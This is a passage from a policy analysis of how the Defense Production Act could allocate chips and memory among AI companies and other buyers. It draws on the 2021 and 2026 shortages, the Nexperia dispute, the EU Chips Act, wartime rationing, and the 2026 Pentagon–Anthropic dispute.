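A foreign chipmaker's American subsidiary has to obey American law. A rated order could move one customer ahead of others at TSMC's factories in Arizona or Samsung's in Texas. The government could probably also require a California sales office to fill a rated order from imported memory it already had in stock. It would have much more trouble using the subsidiary to make the parent company ship more memory from Korea. If Washington often used rated orders to claim imported memory, foreign companies might keep less stock in the United States, which would leave American buyers worse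 off in the next shortage.

Customers may have more influence. Nvidia, Apple and the big cloud companies pay foreign plants for capacity long in advance, and a supplier that expects to sell to them for another decade has a reason to be flexible. An American official who wants 5,000 more memory stacks might get them sooner by asking Nvidia to negotiate with SK Hynix than by asking the Korean government. This works only if Nvidia wants the same thing as the official or has a rated order that obliges it to try.

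The US government can also threaten tariffs to get chipmakers to build in the United States. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said memory makers could either build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff. The same month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal. Such pressure may eventually put more factories where the DPA can reach them, but a new memory plant takes years to build, and a tariff in the meantime makes scarce imported chips more expensive.

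Export controls, another source of pressure, do reach abroad. American rules can forbid a foreign factory to sell certain chips to a listed buyer if the factory used American technology to make them. But such a ban does not require the factory to sell to anyone else, so TSMC could obey every export rule and still give its next free production slot to a European company.

Recent chip diplomacy has followed the same pattern. At a summit in June 2026, a senior American diplomat argued that advanced semiconductors and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026). It is easier for allies to agree to keep chips from a rival than to agree on which of them should get a particular batch first.

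### The 2021 car-chip shortage

Carmakers cut their chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By the time car sales recovered, makers of phones and computers had taken the chip factories' capacity. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce carmakers' output that year by 7.7 million vehicles. Most of the missing parts were cheap, older designs, such as the microcontrollers that operate car windows and brakes, and many came from factories in Asia.

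The Biden administration considered the DPA but began with persuasion. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pressed TSMC to look after American carmakers, and the German and Japanese governments also appealed to Taiwan. TSMC said it would make 60 percent more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020. No rated order could have forced so large an increase from a Taiwanese plant, but TSMC also had commercial reasons to sell more chips, and nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the diplomacy.

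Officials still did not know where the chips were going. Carmakers suspected others of hoarding, and chipmakers suspected customers of ordering twice what they needed. Baker's policy brief from that April, *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), had argued that the act's survey power was most useful when foreign companies made the key supplies and the government needed to find American firms that could replace them.

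In September 2021, Commerce published a voluntary request for information with a deadline of November 8. It asked chipmakers for their inventories, order backlogs, delivery times and three largest customers for each product, and asked how they divided chips among customers during shortages. It asked buyers which chips they could not get and how much production they had lost. Raimondo warned that if companies did not cooperate, she would have no choice but to compel them, and the administration was considering using the DPA to do so.

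The warning partly worked. More than 150 companies and other respondents answered, including nearly every major chipmaker. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix replied but withheld confidential details about individual customers, and the South Korean government had raised its companies' concerns with Washington. Commerce did not compel anyone to supply the missing details. It could have demanded records from the companies' American offices, but the companies would probably have resisted handing over their customer lists more than anything else.

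In January 2022, the Commerce Department reported that the typical chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. A brief closure at one foreign plant could therefore stop an American assembly line. The department also found that median demand was up to 17 percent higher than in 2019 and that chip plants were already running at more than 90 percent of capacity. The main bottleneck was factory capacity for older types of chips, so reshuffling orders could help some carmakers only by taking chips from other buyers.

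The department promised to work with companies on the worst shortages and to look into reports of unusually high prices, but it issued no priority orders. The findings helped the administration argue for the chip subsidies that Congress passed in July 2022. Car production recovered as new capacity opened and demand for phones and computers fell. The request helped diagnose the shortages, but there is little evidence that it delivered many chips.

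### Nexperia in 2025

The Dutch government went further in 2025 with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. Nexperia makes billions of simple diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each and go into cars, appliances and power supplies. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on an export blacklist in December 2024. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended the blacklist's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which included Nexperia.

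The next day, Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 Dutch law that no minister had used before. For up to a year, Nexperia could not move assets, technology or operations, or make certain staff changes, without his approval. He did not take ownership of the company or tell its factories what to produce. He said he feared that Nexperia's management would move technology and production out of Europe, and that the chips would be unavailable in an emergency. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a court-appointed administrator.

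Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempted from the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. Even so, the episode shows how Washington can influence a foreign factory without a rated order, if the factory needs access to American trade and a friendly government has its own reasons to act.

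China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70 percent of the chips from those wafers went to a plant in Dongguan for packaging. The ban therefore kept most of the company's finished chips in China, even though the Netherlands controlled its headquarters. Later that month, the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment, and the plant began to run out of them.

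Carmakers felt the effect within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, Bosch reduced working hours at plants in Germany and Portugal, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some lines. Other companies make similar diodes, but a carmaker must test a replacement part before using it, which can take months.

China agreed to let civilian shipments resume in early November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 and called the step a show of goodwill. But the court's measures stayed in place, and the company remained split. Nexperia's Chinese arm rejected instructions from the Nijmegen headquarters and looked for wafer suppliers in China. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

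The order may have kept some technology in Europe, but it made the goods it was supposed to protect harder to get for several months. An American order to an AI chip company would be less likely to provoke the governments of Taiwan or South Korea, which are friendly and profit from American demand. But any government along the supply route can stop a shipment, and Washington would face the same problem if it tried to take over a company whose packaging plant was in a hostile country.

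### Europe's priority-rated orders

The European Union had its own emergency chip powers by the time of the Nexperia dispute. The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, lets the European Commission issue "priority-rated orders" that take precedence over a factory's other contracts. The Commission can issue these orders far less often than the US government can issue its similarly named ones.

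Under the DPAS, an official with an approved program can issue a rated order without a declared crisis. In the EU, the Commission must first propose a "crisis stage", and member governments must activate it by a qualified majority. They can do so only if a serious shortage prevents the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors such as health, energy, transport or defense. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months unless governments extend it. During that time, the Commission may use priority-rated orders only as a last resort.

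The European orders also bind fewer factories. They apply to plants that have received a special status under the Chips Act, and to other chip companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money. Other European companies can refuse, while an American company must comply whether or not it has received a subsidy. Like American suppliers, a European factory that obeys is protected from claims by the customers it delays and can charge a fair and reasonable price.

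The European Chips Act allows heavier fines than the DPA. A company that ignores a priority-rated order may have to pay up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day of delay. For a company with sales of €10 million a day, that is up to €150,000 a day, while the DPA's maximum fine is $10,000 in total. Unlike the DPA, the Chips Act does not provide for prison sentences.

The act also requires a chip company in the EU to tell the Commission if it receives a foreign priority-rated order. If that order would seriously affect critical sectors in Europe, and the crisis stage is active, the Commission can require the company to put European orders first. An American agency might persuade a German chipmaker to move its order forward, and the Commission could then move it back behind European ones. If a company had factories on both continents, the US and the EU could each have the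 legal power to put their own orders first at the local plant.

The EU did not use the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage. Priority-rated orders would probably have helped little, since the finished chips were in China and Nexperia's European wafer plant lacked the packaging capacity to replace the Dongguan plant. The Commission could have used the crisis stage to gather information from companies or to buy chips jointly for several countries, but joint buying would not have increased the supply either.

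The Commission was already preparing a revision, commonly called Chips Act 2.0, and held a public consultation on it from September to November 2025. A stronger crisis power could let the Commission act earlier or reach factories that took no subsidies, but it would not give the Commission control of foreign packaging plants. It would also do little for an AI project, because Europe has hardly any capacity to make leading accelerators or HBM.

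### The memory shortage of 2026

In the 2026 shortage, other buyers wanted to restrain AI companies' purchases. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips is made on the same kind of wafers as ordinary computer memory (DRAM), but it needs roughly three times as much wafer area for the same amount of storage. Each factory line that switches to HBM therefore removes a good deal of ordinary memory from the market. Makers of phones, cars and medical devices need that memory and have found it hard to outbid data centers.

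Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the flash memory that stores files, according to December 2026 figures from the market researcher IDC. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million, which would make 2027 the first year below a billion since 2012 (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9 percent in 2026 and 11.2 percent in 2027.

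The damage is greatest among cheap phones. IDC forecasts that shipments of phones priced below $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide phone shipments have already fallen, by a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

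By June, some of the losers had asked the Trump administration for help through an industry coalition, which feared higher prices in the car, medical and telecommunications sectors (Uko 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). The chip industry group SEMI replied with a letter to cabinet members Scott Bessent, Pete Hegseth, Howard Lutnick and Marco Rubio, opposing interventions that would "distort pricing or capacity decisions" (Deutscher 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). SEMI preferred long-term supply contracts and tax relief for buyers of consumer electronics. It also wanted to extend tax breaks for American production (Constantin 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*).

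SEMI's members include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which profit from high memory prices, so it has a stake in the policies it recommends. Its argument about investment is still reasonable, because a company that expects the government to cap its prices or choose its customers has less reason to spend billions of dollars on another plant. Tax relief for phone buyers is a weaker idea, because it would give people more money to spend on the same supply of memory and might mostly raise the price.

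SEMI expects memory capacity to grow 19 percent a year, which would double it in about four years. Whether this is enough depends on AI demand. Suppose the world can make 100 units of memory and AI uses 50. After two years of 19 percent growth, there would be about 142 units. If AI demand doubled in that time, AI would use 100 and leave 42 for everyone else, 17 percent less than they have now. If AI demand rose by only half, other buyers would have 67 units, a third more than now. They would still have 50 units if AI demand grew about 35 percent a year.

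New capacity is likely to go to AI and servers first, and IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, as Gangwar reports. But Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility of future overcapacity, and memory makers have repeatedly built too much and seen prices collapse. If a government ordered or subsidized a large expansion in 2026, the new plants might open just as demand fell.

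In July, some members of Congress asked Lutnick to ban Chinese memory chips from the United States and to urge allies to do the same, because Apple and other American companies were trying to buy them (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). A ban might protect supply chains from Chinese pressure of the kind that hurt Nexperia's customers. It would also reduce supply in the short run, removing one of the few alternatives for companies that had lost their memory supplies to data centers.

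A rated order could help a particular buyer hurt by the shortage. If Homeland Security approved a program for hospital equipment, for example, a manufacturer of heart monitors could receive authority to rate its memory orders, and Micron would have to fill them ahead of unrated orders from data centers. Micron sells about a quarter of the world's DRAM, and heart monitors need very little of it, so the order would barely affect AI. Protecting every phone maker, carmaker and hospital this way would be far harder, because most of Micron's customers would then have ratings and the government would have to decide how much memory each should get.

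## Rationing scarce computing equipment among users

A priority rating helps a buyer only if most other buyers lack one. When too many buyers hold ratings for the same chips, officials can use the DPA's allocation power to divide a company's whole output among different uses.

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Commerce's rules, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provide for three kinds of allocation order. A *set-aside* requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. Nvidia might have to hold back 5 percent of each month's accelerators, for example, so that a sudden military order would not displace other customers. A *directive* requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as ending production of one transformer model and using the steel for another. An *allotment* sets the maximum quantity that may go to a particular use, such as 20,000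 accelerators a quarter for medical research.

Companies have less room to refuse allocation orders than rated orders. The allocation rules don't exempt goods that a company makes only for itself, so Commerce could include the chips Google designs for its own data centers. A company that cannot fully comply must tell Commerce immediately and do as much as it can. Companies may not charge more for the goods because of the order.

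Commerce may allocate computing equipment only when rated orders cannot secure enough of it for national defense, or when relying on them would severely disrupt the ordinary economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that names the goods and suppliers, gives each purpose a share, sets start and end dates, and assesses the effect on civilian buyers. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and it may not ration at the retail level. Commerce could therefore divide accelerators among cloud companies but could not limit how many graphics cards a shop sells to each customer.

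### The finding for civilian markets

To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the Secretary of Commerce must also make a written finding and get the president to approve it. Under the Government Publishing Office's text of the U.S. Code, the finding must establish that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that defense needs for it "cannot otherwise be met without creating a significant dislocation of the normal distribution" in the civilian market, severe enough "to create appreciable hardship".

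Baker shortens the second part of the finding to say only that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. That version would make the finding very hard to justify for AI chips, because the Pentagon can nearly always get its accelerators with rated orders. Under the full wording, the president can make the finding if rated orders would supply the Pentagon but cause serious hardship for civilian buyers. Controls would then spread the shortage more evenly.

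The full wording still does not fit some shortages well. If phone makers lack memory chips because cloud companies have outbid them, defense needs have not caused the hardship. Officials would have to argue that the cloud companies' data centers are part of national defense.

The finding applies to a "material", while the allocation power also covers services and facilities, so the government might be able to ration time on existing cloud machines without making the finding. But the act's definition of materials includes some services connected with their use, so a cautious president would probably make the finding anyway.

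### Too many top priorities

During the Second World War, the US system for prioritizing contracts failed because too many received the top rating. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) says the system began with ratings of A, B and C, each divided into ten bands. An official who gave a contract a low rating risked being blamed if it ran late, so A-1 was the safe choice. Contractors could rate their own subcontracts, and they chose A-1 too. The rating soon became little more than a "hunting license" for materials, which let contractors look for supplies but didn't guarantee they would get them.

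In November 1941, officials split the A-1 priority rating into ten grades, and they later added higher ones, up to AAA. But finer grades could not make up for a shortage of metal. If mills have 100 tons of steel and top-rated orders for 140, 40 tons of those orders will go unfilled however they are graded. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines, and possibly hundreds, closed briefly for lack of materials, according to the Bureau of the Budget's war history, *Full Tide of War*.

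Some of the demand came from projects that could never have run as planned. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996) cites the historian Alan Milward's account of new factories that were built with government help but had no chance of getting enough raw materials. A modern equivalent would be a data center with a rated order for accelerators but no prospect of a power connection.

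The War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilization from January 1942, first tried to review each manufacturer's needs separately. Under its Production Requirements Plan, companies reported their contracts and stocks, and the board decided what each could buy. The board had too few staff for the job, and some of its own officials opposed the plan. By late 1942 it was ready to try something simpler.

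### The Controlled Materials Plan

The replacement was the work of Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board that year. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminum, which most weapons needed. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) allowed officials to add other materials, but they kept to these three. Instead of ranking individual orders, the board gave each government program a budget of metal:

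1. Subcontractors listed how much metal they needed to make one unit of each product. They sent these "bills of materials" to the main contractors.
2. The main contractors added their own needs and sent the totals to the agency buying the goods, such as the Navy. The plan called these buyers "claimant agencies".
3. Each agency submitted a claim to the board, which compared all the claims with the expected supply.
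4. The board gave each agency an allotment, and the agency had to cut its program to fit.
5. The agencies divided their allotments among contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors. Each share had a number that worked like a ration ticket.
6. Mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

Companies that sold common parts to many customers got their allotments directly from the board. Anyone who cheated faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

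The board set the Navy's total supply of steel and let the Navy divide it among its ships. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the plan as a retreat from detailed control. The plan still took a great deal of work. Gropman counts 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 classes of aluminum products, each with its own allotments.

### What the plan achieved

The figures for the last quarter of 1943, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff, show how far claims could depart from needs.

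| | Carbon steel (million short tons) | Copper (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' claims | 19.6 | 450 |
| Estimated supply | 15.4 | 345 |
| Board's allotments to agencies | 16.7 | 364 |
| Agencies' allotments to main contractors | 15.9 | 331 |

The agencies claimed 31 percent more copper than the country expected to have, then gave their contractors 4 percent less than the supply. Some programs had shrunk in the meantime, and some agencies had exaggerated because they expected the board to cut their requests. An official who looked only at the claims would have seen a severe shortage when there was hardly any shortage left.

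Monthly figures make it hard to credit the plan, as many historians have, with the huge rise in American munitions output from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices. The plan became compulsory in July 1943, when output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that growth sped up after the attack on Pearl Harbor and slowed around the end of 1943, with no general acceleration that the plan could explain. They give more of the credit to the profits and wages that drew companies and workers into war production.

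This is good evidence that the plan did not cause the surge, but weaker evidence about what rationing can do in a severe shortage, because the worst of the shortage had passed before the plan took full effect. Gropman thinks the plan worked well for controlling what factories built and when, though it took many thousands of people and much time to run. It may have reduced confusion without raising total output much.

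Eight months passed between the plan's announcement and its compulsory use, partly because the board struggled to find people who understood the metals trade and would move to Washington. A similar delay could be a problem for rationing AI chips, because in that time AI companies can release a new generation of models and change their minds about which chips they need.

### From the Korean War to 2026

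During the Korean War, the Truman administration used its new DPA powers to ration metals again, beginning with simple percentage cuts. Time magazine reported that it cut copper for non-defense uses by 15 percent for the first two months of 1951 and 20 percent for March. Time also reported that, from April, makers of cars, televisions and stoves had to use 20 percent less steel than in the first half of 1950, with a 30 percent cut planned from July.

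On July 1, 1951, the Controlled Materials Plan returned for defense production. Time reported that civilian manufacturers would at first have to scramble for whatever metal remained. Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951) describes an easier route for research laboratories, which could certify their own need for small amounts each quarter, including five tons of carbon steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel. A similar rule for AI accelerators could spare a university that wants a few dozen from competing with companies that want a hundred thousand.

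In 1953, Congress restricted civilian controls to the special cases covered by the finding, and the plan ended that year. Officials have hardly used allocation since. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that defense contractors suffered less than other companies in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974 because they had priority ratings. It recommended that Congress consider extending priorities and allocations to other vital programs, such as energy development.

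In 2021, Baker found no apparent use of allocation since the Korean War except a standing arrangement that lets the military call on civilian aircraft. Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic, and Commerce's 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap is a newer case. None of these required officials to divide a leading technology among thousands of commercial users, so a rationing program for AI chips would have little recent practice or case law to follow.

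### Who would claim, and who would decide

Officials would first have to choose where in the supply chain to ration. High-bandwidth memory is a poor place to start because most of it comes from Korean companies outside the DPA's reach. Finished accelerators would be easier to ration because a few American companies design most of them. Commerce could tell Nvidia how to divide the chips it imports, much as the War Production Board told mills which orders to fill. Transformers would be harder because manufacturers often build a large one for a particular site, and another buyer may be unable to use it.

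The Department of Defense would submit claims for the armed forces, and the Energy Department for its national laboratories. Health and Human Services could speak for hospitals and the National Science Foundation for universities. Homeland Security, which sponsors most civilian DPA programs, would probably represent cloud companies and AI labs, or have to choose another agency to do it. Commerce would write the plan and issue the orders. The White House would presumably settle the worst disputes, since a large allotment could determine which lab trained the next leading model.

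These officials would need to know how many accelerators each supplier could deliver, by model and month, how many each applicant already had, and when each data center would have power. They would also need a common unit for counting accelerators, because a new one can do several times the work of an older one. In 1943 the Navy had trouble estimating how much copper its own contracts needed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A cloud company's need for chips may be even harder to predict, because it depends on what its customers do next year.

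Rationing chips to cloud companies would be especially hard because one machine can serve a hospital in the morning and train a chatbot at night. If Commerce gave a company extra accelerators for medical work, it would have to check that the company used them, or an equal amount of its existing capacity, for that purpose. Commerce could instead give each cloud company one allotment and let it choose among its customers, as the wartime board did with makers of common parts. That would require far fewer inspectors, but Commerce would give up most of its control over how people used the chips.

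### Dividing 100 units

Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 accelerators next quarter. The armed forces claim 30 and civilians claim 130. If officials meet the defense claim in full, civilians receive 70, about 54 percent of what they asked for.

The table divides the civilian claims among three groups and shows three possible results, rounded to whole units.

| | Original claim | Equal percentage cut | Hospitals and universities first | Equal cut after AI labs double their claim |
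|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cloud companies | 60 | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| AI labs | 50 | 27 | 23 | 39 |
| Hospitals and universities | 20 | 11 | 20 | 8 |

The armed forces could have obtained their 30 units with ordinary rated orders. The allotments add a rule for dividing the other 70, which buyers would otherwise compete for by paying more or ordering earlier. Giving hospitals and universities everything they ask for makes a fairly small difference to the other civilians, who receive 45 percent of their claims instead of 54 percent.

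AI labs can gain 12 units by doubling their claim, even if their needs have not changed. If every civilian group did the same, each would get its original allotment, and officials would learn almost nothing from the claims. Officials could avoid this by basing allotments on past purchases, as with the steel cuts of 1951. But a lab founded last year would get very little, and today's largest buyers would keep their lead while rationing lasted.

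### Could officials choose well?

Prices already ration accelerators without requiring buyers to file claims. The main argument for replacing prices is that the highest bidder may not have the most important use. A hospital system may be unable to outbid an AI lab for the chips it needs to process scans, even though a delay would harm its patients more than it would harm the lab's investors.

Rationing can also stop companies from starting more projects than they can finish. If builders begin 20 data centers when there are enough transformers for 10, they may tie up workers and equipment at sites that cannot open. With early allotments, they would know which ones to postpone. Rationing could also direct chips to sites that have power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. If 10 of the 100 units in the example would otherwise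 sit in a warehouse, sending them to a building with electricity would increase working compute by 10 units that quarter.

The objection is that officials would often choose badly. Gropman recounts that Army officials opposed supplying metal for farm machinery and coal-mining repair parts, though the war effort needed both food and coal. The Navy wanted aluminum for ship furniture when aircraft factories were short of it. The Army wanted to stop newspapers from using their paper ration to print comic strips. These officials at least shared a goal and had a military plan, but no comparable plan exists for deciding whether a new coding model should get more chips than a drug company or a bank.

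Rationing would also make political favor very valuable. Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000 under its maker's existing terms but would sell for $60,000 on the open market. Because the maker cannot raise its price in response to the order, an allotment of 10,000 accelerators would be worth $200 million more than the recipient paid for it. Companies would spend heavily on lobbying for a benefit that size, and a president could use allotments to reward friends or punish critics.

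Officials could probably protect a few small and clearly important users without doing much harm, but they don't know enough to rank the big cloud companies and AI labs against one another. Baker, who favors wider use of the DPA for AI, suggests reserving allocation for an emergency, such as a war or an AI breakthrough that gives a rival a decisive security advantage. That seems about right, because in an emergency a quick, rough division of chips could be better than a long fight over contracts.

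### The rule against hoarding

Section 102 of the DPA addresses hoarding, one cause of shortages, without requiring officials to divide the whole supply. It forbids people and companies from accumulating certain materials beyond their reasonable needs or stockpiling them for resale above prevailing market prices. It covers only "designated scarce materials", according to the heading in the U.S. Code's *Priorities and Allocations* (2023). The president must publish each designation and may attach conditions to it. President Trump delegated this power for medical supplies in March 2020.

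A reasonable need would be hard to define for AI chips. A company with 50,000 accelerators in storage might be waiting for a building to open next month, or it might be keeping the chips from a rival. The president could set a simple limit, such as 90 days' worth of uninstalled chips. That would not stop a company from ordering twice what it needed, because it accumulates nothing until the chips arrive. A company could also avoid the limit by installing chips and barely using them. The rule is therefore better suited to speculators who stockpile chips than to cloud companies that want to stay ahead of competitors.

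### Agreements among competitors

Companies could solve some of these problems themselves if they could share their plans without legal risk. A cloud company whose new building has no power until the fall might trade its spring delivery for the fall delivery of a competitor with empty racks. More chips would then be running in the spring without an allocation order. Two companies can already arrange a single swap, but regular exchanges of capacity plans among all the big buyers and suppliers could lead to an antitrust case.

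Section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defense against an antitrust case if they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The sponsoring official must find the agreement necessary for national defense. The attorney general, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose. The attorney general and the commission's chair then monitor what the companies do.

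In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored an agreement of this kind that let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. The antitrust protection covered only activities that FEMA approved. Meetings were supposed to be public unless they would reveal trade secrets or other confidential business information, and FEMA had kept them closed as of April 2021, according to Baker. Closing the meetings may have been necessary for the companies to speak frankly, but it made the agreement hard for outsiders to judge.

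Baker found no apparent record of earlier agreements and says section 708 is so confusing that it deters use. But the Maritime Administration has long had agreements under that section with shipping companies to carry military cargo in a crisis, and in 2025 the Energy Department used it to form a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. The nuclear consortium is the closer model for AI because its members are commercial companies trying to expand a supply chain before an emergency.

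A chip agreement would need close supervision, because companies that share information to fill empty racks could also use it to keep prices high. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and other memory makers pleaded guilty in the 2000s to fixing the price of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that is again in short supply. The defense in section 708 applies only to American antitrust law, so Korean or European regulators could still penalize memory makers for sharing plans at a meeting the US government organized.

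## Demands on AI companies for reports, models and production

Congress wrote the priority and allocation powers to decide who gets a product. Since 2023, officials have also looked to the DPA to influence what AI companies tell the government, the terms on which they supply their models, and who runs them. The Biden administration demanded reports on large training runs. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without limits on their use. In November, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using the act to help Nvidia's chief executive get his job back. Only the reporting demand is known to have gone beyond threats or discussion.

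### Reports on large training runs

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the DPA to require regular reports from companies that were developing the largest AI models or planned to do so. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters, defined as machines in one data center with fast connections and a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

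These thresholds were high for 2023. Training on 30,000 accelerators that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would take about 96 days to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4, then the best-known large model, had probably used about a fifth as many operations. A cluster would need roughly 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, to reach the reporting threshold. At full speed, it could pass the training threshold in under 12 days.

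Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the work from spies and hackers, and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who has them can use to run a copy. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and explain what they had done about the problems. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of their machines. The rules did not let officials stop a training run or block a release based on this information.

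Companies were due to start reporting their safety test results in early 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year and proposed a permanent rule in September. Under the proposal, a company would notify Commerce each quarter if it expected to cross a threshold within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

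### Was it a survey or a safety regime?

Section 705 of the DPA, part of Title VII, lets the president collect information to administer the act and to study whether American industry can support national defense. Critics of the Biden order, many of them Republicans, thought it stretched this power. They believed Congress had meant officials to count factories and look for shortages, and had never authorized continuing safety oversight of a commercial technology. The requirement to report red-team results was the hardest to defend, because those results concern how a product behaves rather than how much of it the country can make.

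The reply was that the armed forces had begun to depend on commercial AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply models that were reliable and hard to steal. The Commerce Department had also surveyed defense suppliers under the act for decades. The argument from military need is stronger for reports on training plans, computing clusters and the security of model weights than for tests of whether a chatbot gives consumers bad advice. It could, however, cover tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

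No court ruled on the question before President Trump revoked the order. The reporting rule would probably have survived a challenge, at least in part, because the statute's wording is broad and filing a report is a small burden for a large AI company. Rozenshtein notes that the precedent makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, though it does not settle whether a more coercive demand would be lawful. The revocation did not change the statute, so a later president could ask for similar reports without a new law if Congress keeps Title VII in force.

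### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

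In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon officials thought a vendor should have no veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception, which would be a serious drawback in combat.

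Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

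At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

No DPA order appears to have followed, since the court's account of the dispute covers the threat, the ban and the designation but mentions no order. The government came closest to compulsion over the phase-out. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

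### Opposite rulings in two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue in her court, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do this and concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public.

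The DPA threat helped Anthropic in this case. Judge Lin reasoned that an order under the act would treat the company as essential to national security, yet days after the threat Hegseth called it a danger to that security. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

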